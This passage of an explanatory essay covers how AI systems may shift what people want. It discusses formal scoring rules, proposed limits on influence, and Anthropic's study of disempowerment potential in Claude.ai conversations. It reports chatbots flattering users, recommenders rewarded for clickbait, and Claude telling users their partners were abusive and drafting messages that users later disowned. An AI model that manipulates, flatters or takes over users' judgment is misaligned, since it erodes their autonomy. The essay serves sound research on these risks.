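They then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but after exercising she is glad of it and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would be less troubled by nudging Diana. A rule that uses only the ratings and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so any reason to treat them differently has to come from outside the model, such as the content of the new preferences or whether the person learned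 something true on the way to them.

Companies already train systems in ways that roughly resemble these rules. Some train recommender systems to maximise clicks over a long period, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers, which is closer to scoring by final preferences. This may be one reason chatbots flatter their users. A developer could also learn someone's preferences once and train a system to satisfy those preferences from then on.

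That last method can still change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. Making a system optimize only for immediate results doesn't remove the problem either. Clickbait attracts attention at once and reduces trust only later, so such a system would still be rewarded for showing it.

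Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find a weakness in each. The most cautious rule accepts a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the plan's result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing meets this condition.

### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and describe the person in more detail. They divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, identity and values, and treat beliefs separately. They also separate what the system does from how its designers present it. On the nurse's app, picking the next video would be an action, and playing it automatically would be part of the presentation.

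Kanwal and Tran accept that such systems will change what people want. They would have a system aim at the person's well-being, as best it can estimate this, within five limits:

- It shouldn't cause too much conflict between her different layers of preference.
- She should be able to look back on what happened without much regret.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
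- The factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on how far preferences may move is the most useful addition. Suppose the nurse's interest in the cello would have stayed at 8 out of 10 without the app, but with it falls to 7, 6 and 5 over three months. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which total 6. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap at any one time and the total. If the cap on each month's gap were 2, the app would exceed it in the third month, whether or not the nurse minded.

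Enforcing this limit doesn't require deciding whether her new preferences are authentic. But it protects the preferences she would have had without intervention, which may not deserve protection. An assistant that encouraged to eat properly the woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake could exceed the limit by undoing a preference that injustice had shaped. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

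The limit on regret is based on the preferences the person has at the end, so a system could meet it by changing her into someone who approves of the outcome. The other limits make this harder, but a small enough change could still meet all five. Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences and how strict each limit should be.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

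Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions don't match her values. A value judgment is inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning her lasting principles rather than passing likes. In their example, a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest believes the forest matters ecologically. While talking to an AI assistant, she comes under pressure, without realising it, to accept that economic needs should come first. Her factual beliefs are still accurate,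 but her value judgment no longer reflects what she cares about.

This definition is narrower than authenticity in general. It counts a judgment as authentic if it fits the person's values, however those values were formed. If a year on the feed had changed what the nurse valued, and she then judged by her new values, her judgment would still count as authentic.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands their illness. That position creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on how the doctor acts.

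One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. A conversation had severe potential for inauthentic value judgments if, for example, the user systematically handed moral decisions over to Claude. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
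|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Inauthentic value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions out of line with one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are low, but at 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 a day with severe potential for inauthentic value judgments. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

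In one typical pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called the partner toxic or abusive and told the users to leave, and they seldom pushed back. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these verdicts and gave up their judgment voluntarily. In Enoch's terms, they kept their sovereignty, since they could ignore the advice. It is harder to tell whether they were still living by their own commitments.

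The rates are approximate. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still rate a case moderate that a human rated severe, or the reverse.

### What the study leaves unknown

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had actually been disempowered, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of misaligned actions in 0.018 percent. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgments.

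This is weak evidence that Claude left people's value judgments alone. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would miss anyone who had regrets a week later. Someone who wholeheartedly adopts Claude's view of her husband has nothing to regret. Looking for regret is a kind of endorsement test, and like other endorsement tests, it misses the most thorough changes. It can also raise false alarms. A man may say "it wasn't me" because his former girlfriend blocked him, even if the message said exactly what he felt.

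A conversation can get a high rating without having done harm. A woman whose partner really is abusive might ask the same questions, get the same answers and leave, and her life might then fit her own values better. The study didn't compare Claude with friends, priests or advice columnists, who also tell people that they deserve better.

The researchers then classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average in conversations with signs that users had actually made inauthentic value judgments or taken misaligned actions, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users who choose to leave ratings may not be typical. In the same data, conversations with at least moderate potential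 became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell why.

If a company trains a chatbot on such ratings, and people approve of having decisions made for them, the chatbot may learn to do this more often. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected the best using a *preference model*, which developers use to score replies during training. This selection barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The preference model didn't seem to favor them as users did, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

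An experiment could get closer to people's values. Sharma and colleagues review a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that people who had talked to a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. To judge whether that change was inauthentic, researchers would also need to know how much each person had valued the relationship beforehand.

### What could replace revealed preference

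If behaviour is such a poor guide, designers could instead ask people how they want their preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such wishes, and they suggest letting people rate the move from one cognitive state to another. The nurse might give −5 to becoming a furniture fan through a promotion and 3 to becoming one through an evening class. Those ratings would be her own historical test, and a system could respect it without knowing whether philosophers would agree.

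But these ratings are higher-order preferences, so they have the weaknesses of the endorsement test. The gay man in Pettigrew's example, whose preferences adapted to his religious community at every level, would approve of how he had changed. A system could also influence the ratings, perhaps by persuading the nurse that promotions are harmless. Kanwal and Tran call their five limits *meta-preferences*, but they propose these limits themselves, and users may not share them.

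Joe Edelman, who works on how to represent values for AI systems, suggests describing values as *attention policies*, or what a person attends to when making choices she finds meaningful. Two people might both play the cello every evening, one listening for the tone and the other for signs that the neighbours are impressed. A record of their choices would look the same even though their attention policies differ.

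This fits Pettigrew's idea that people can come to new values by attending closely to something. It also relies on attention, which contributes to capture. The nurse watches furniture videos for two hours a night, so designers need a way to exclude attention that doesn't express a value. Edelman counts only choices that people find meaningful, which would probably rule out most scrolling. But someone has to decide which choices are meaningful. If the nurse decides by reflecting, the proposal again depends on her endorsement, and after a year on the feed she may sincerely find the videos meaningful.

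Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, negotiated by the people affected, instead of aiming to satisfy anyone's preferences, because preferences vary with time and context. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Suppose the nurse asks hers at noon to make sure she practises the cello that evening, and at nine o'clock tells it to play videos. An assistant built to satisfy her preferences has to work out which request reflects what she really prefers. One that follows a norm could remind her once about the cello and then play the videos, without settling that question.

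This approach relies least on a test of authenticity but doesn't avoid the subject entirely. The people negotiating the norm need a reason to allow one reminder and forbid ten, or to forbid a promotion designed to make her a fan, and their reasons will probably include ideas about which influences respect her autonomy. Their own preferences may also have adapted. For example, people who have used feeds since childhood might readily agree that a good assistant should start the next video without asking.
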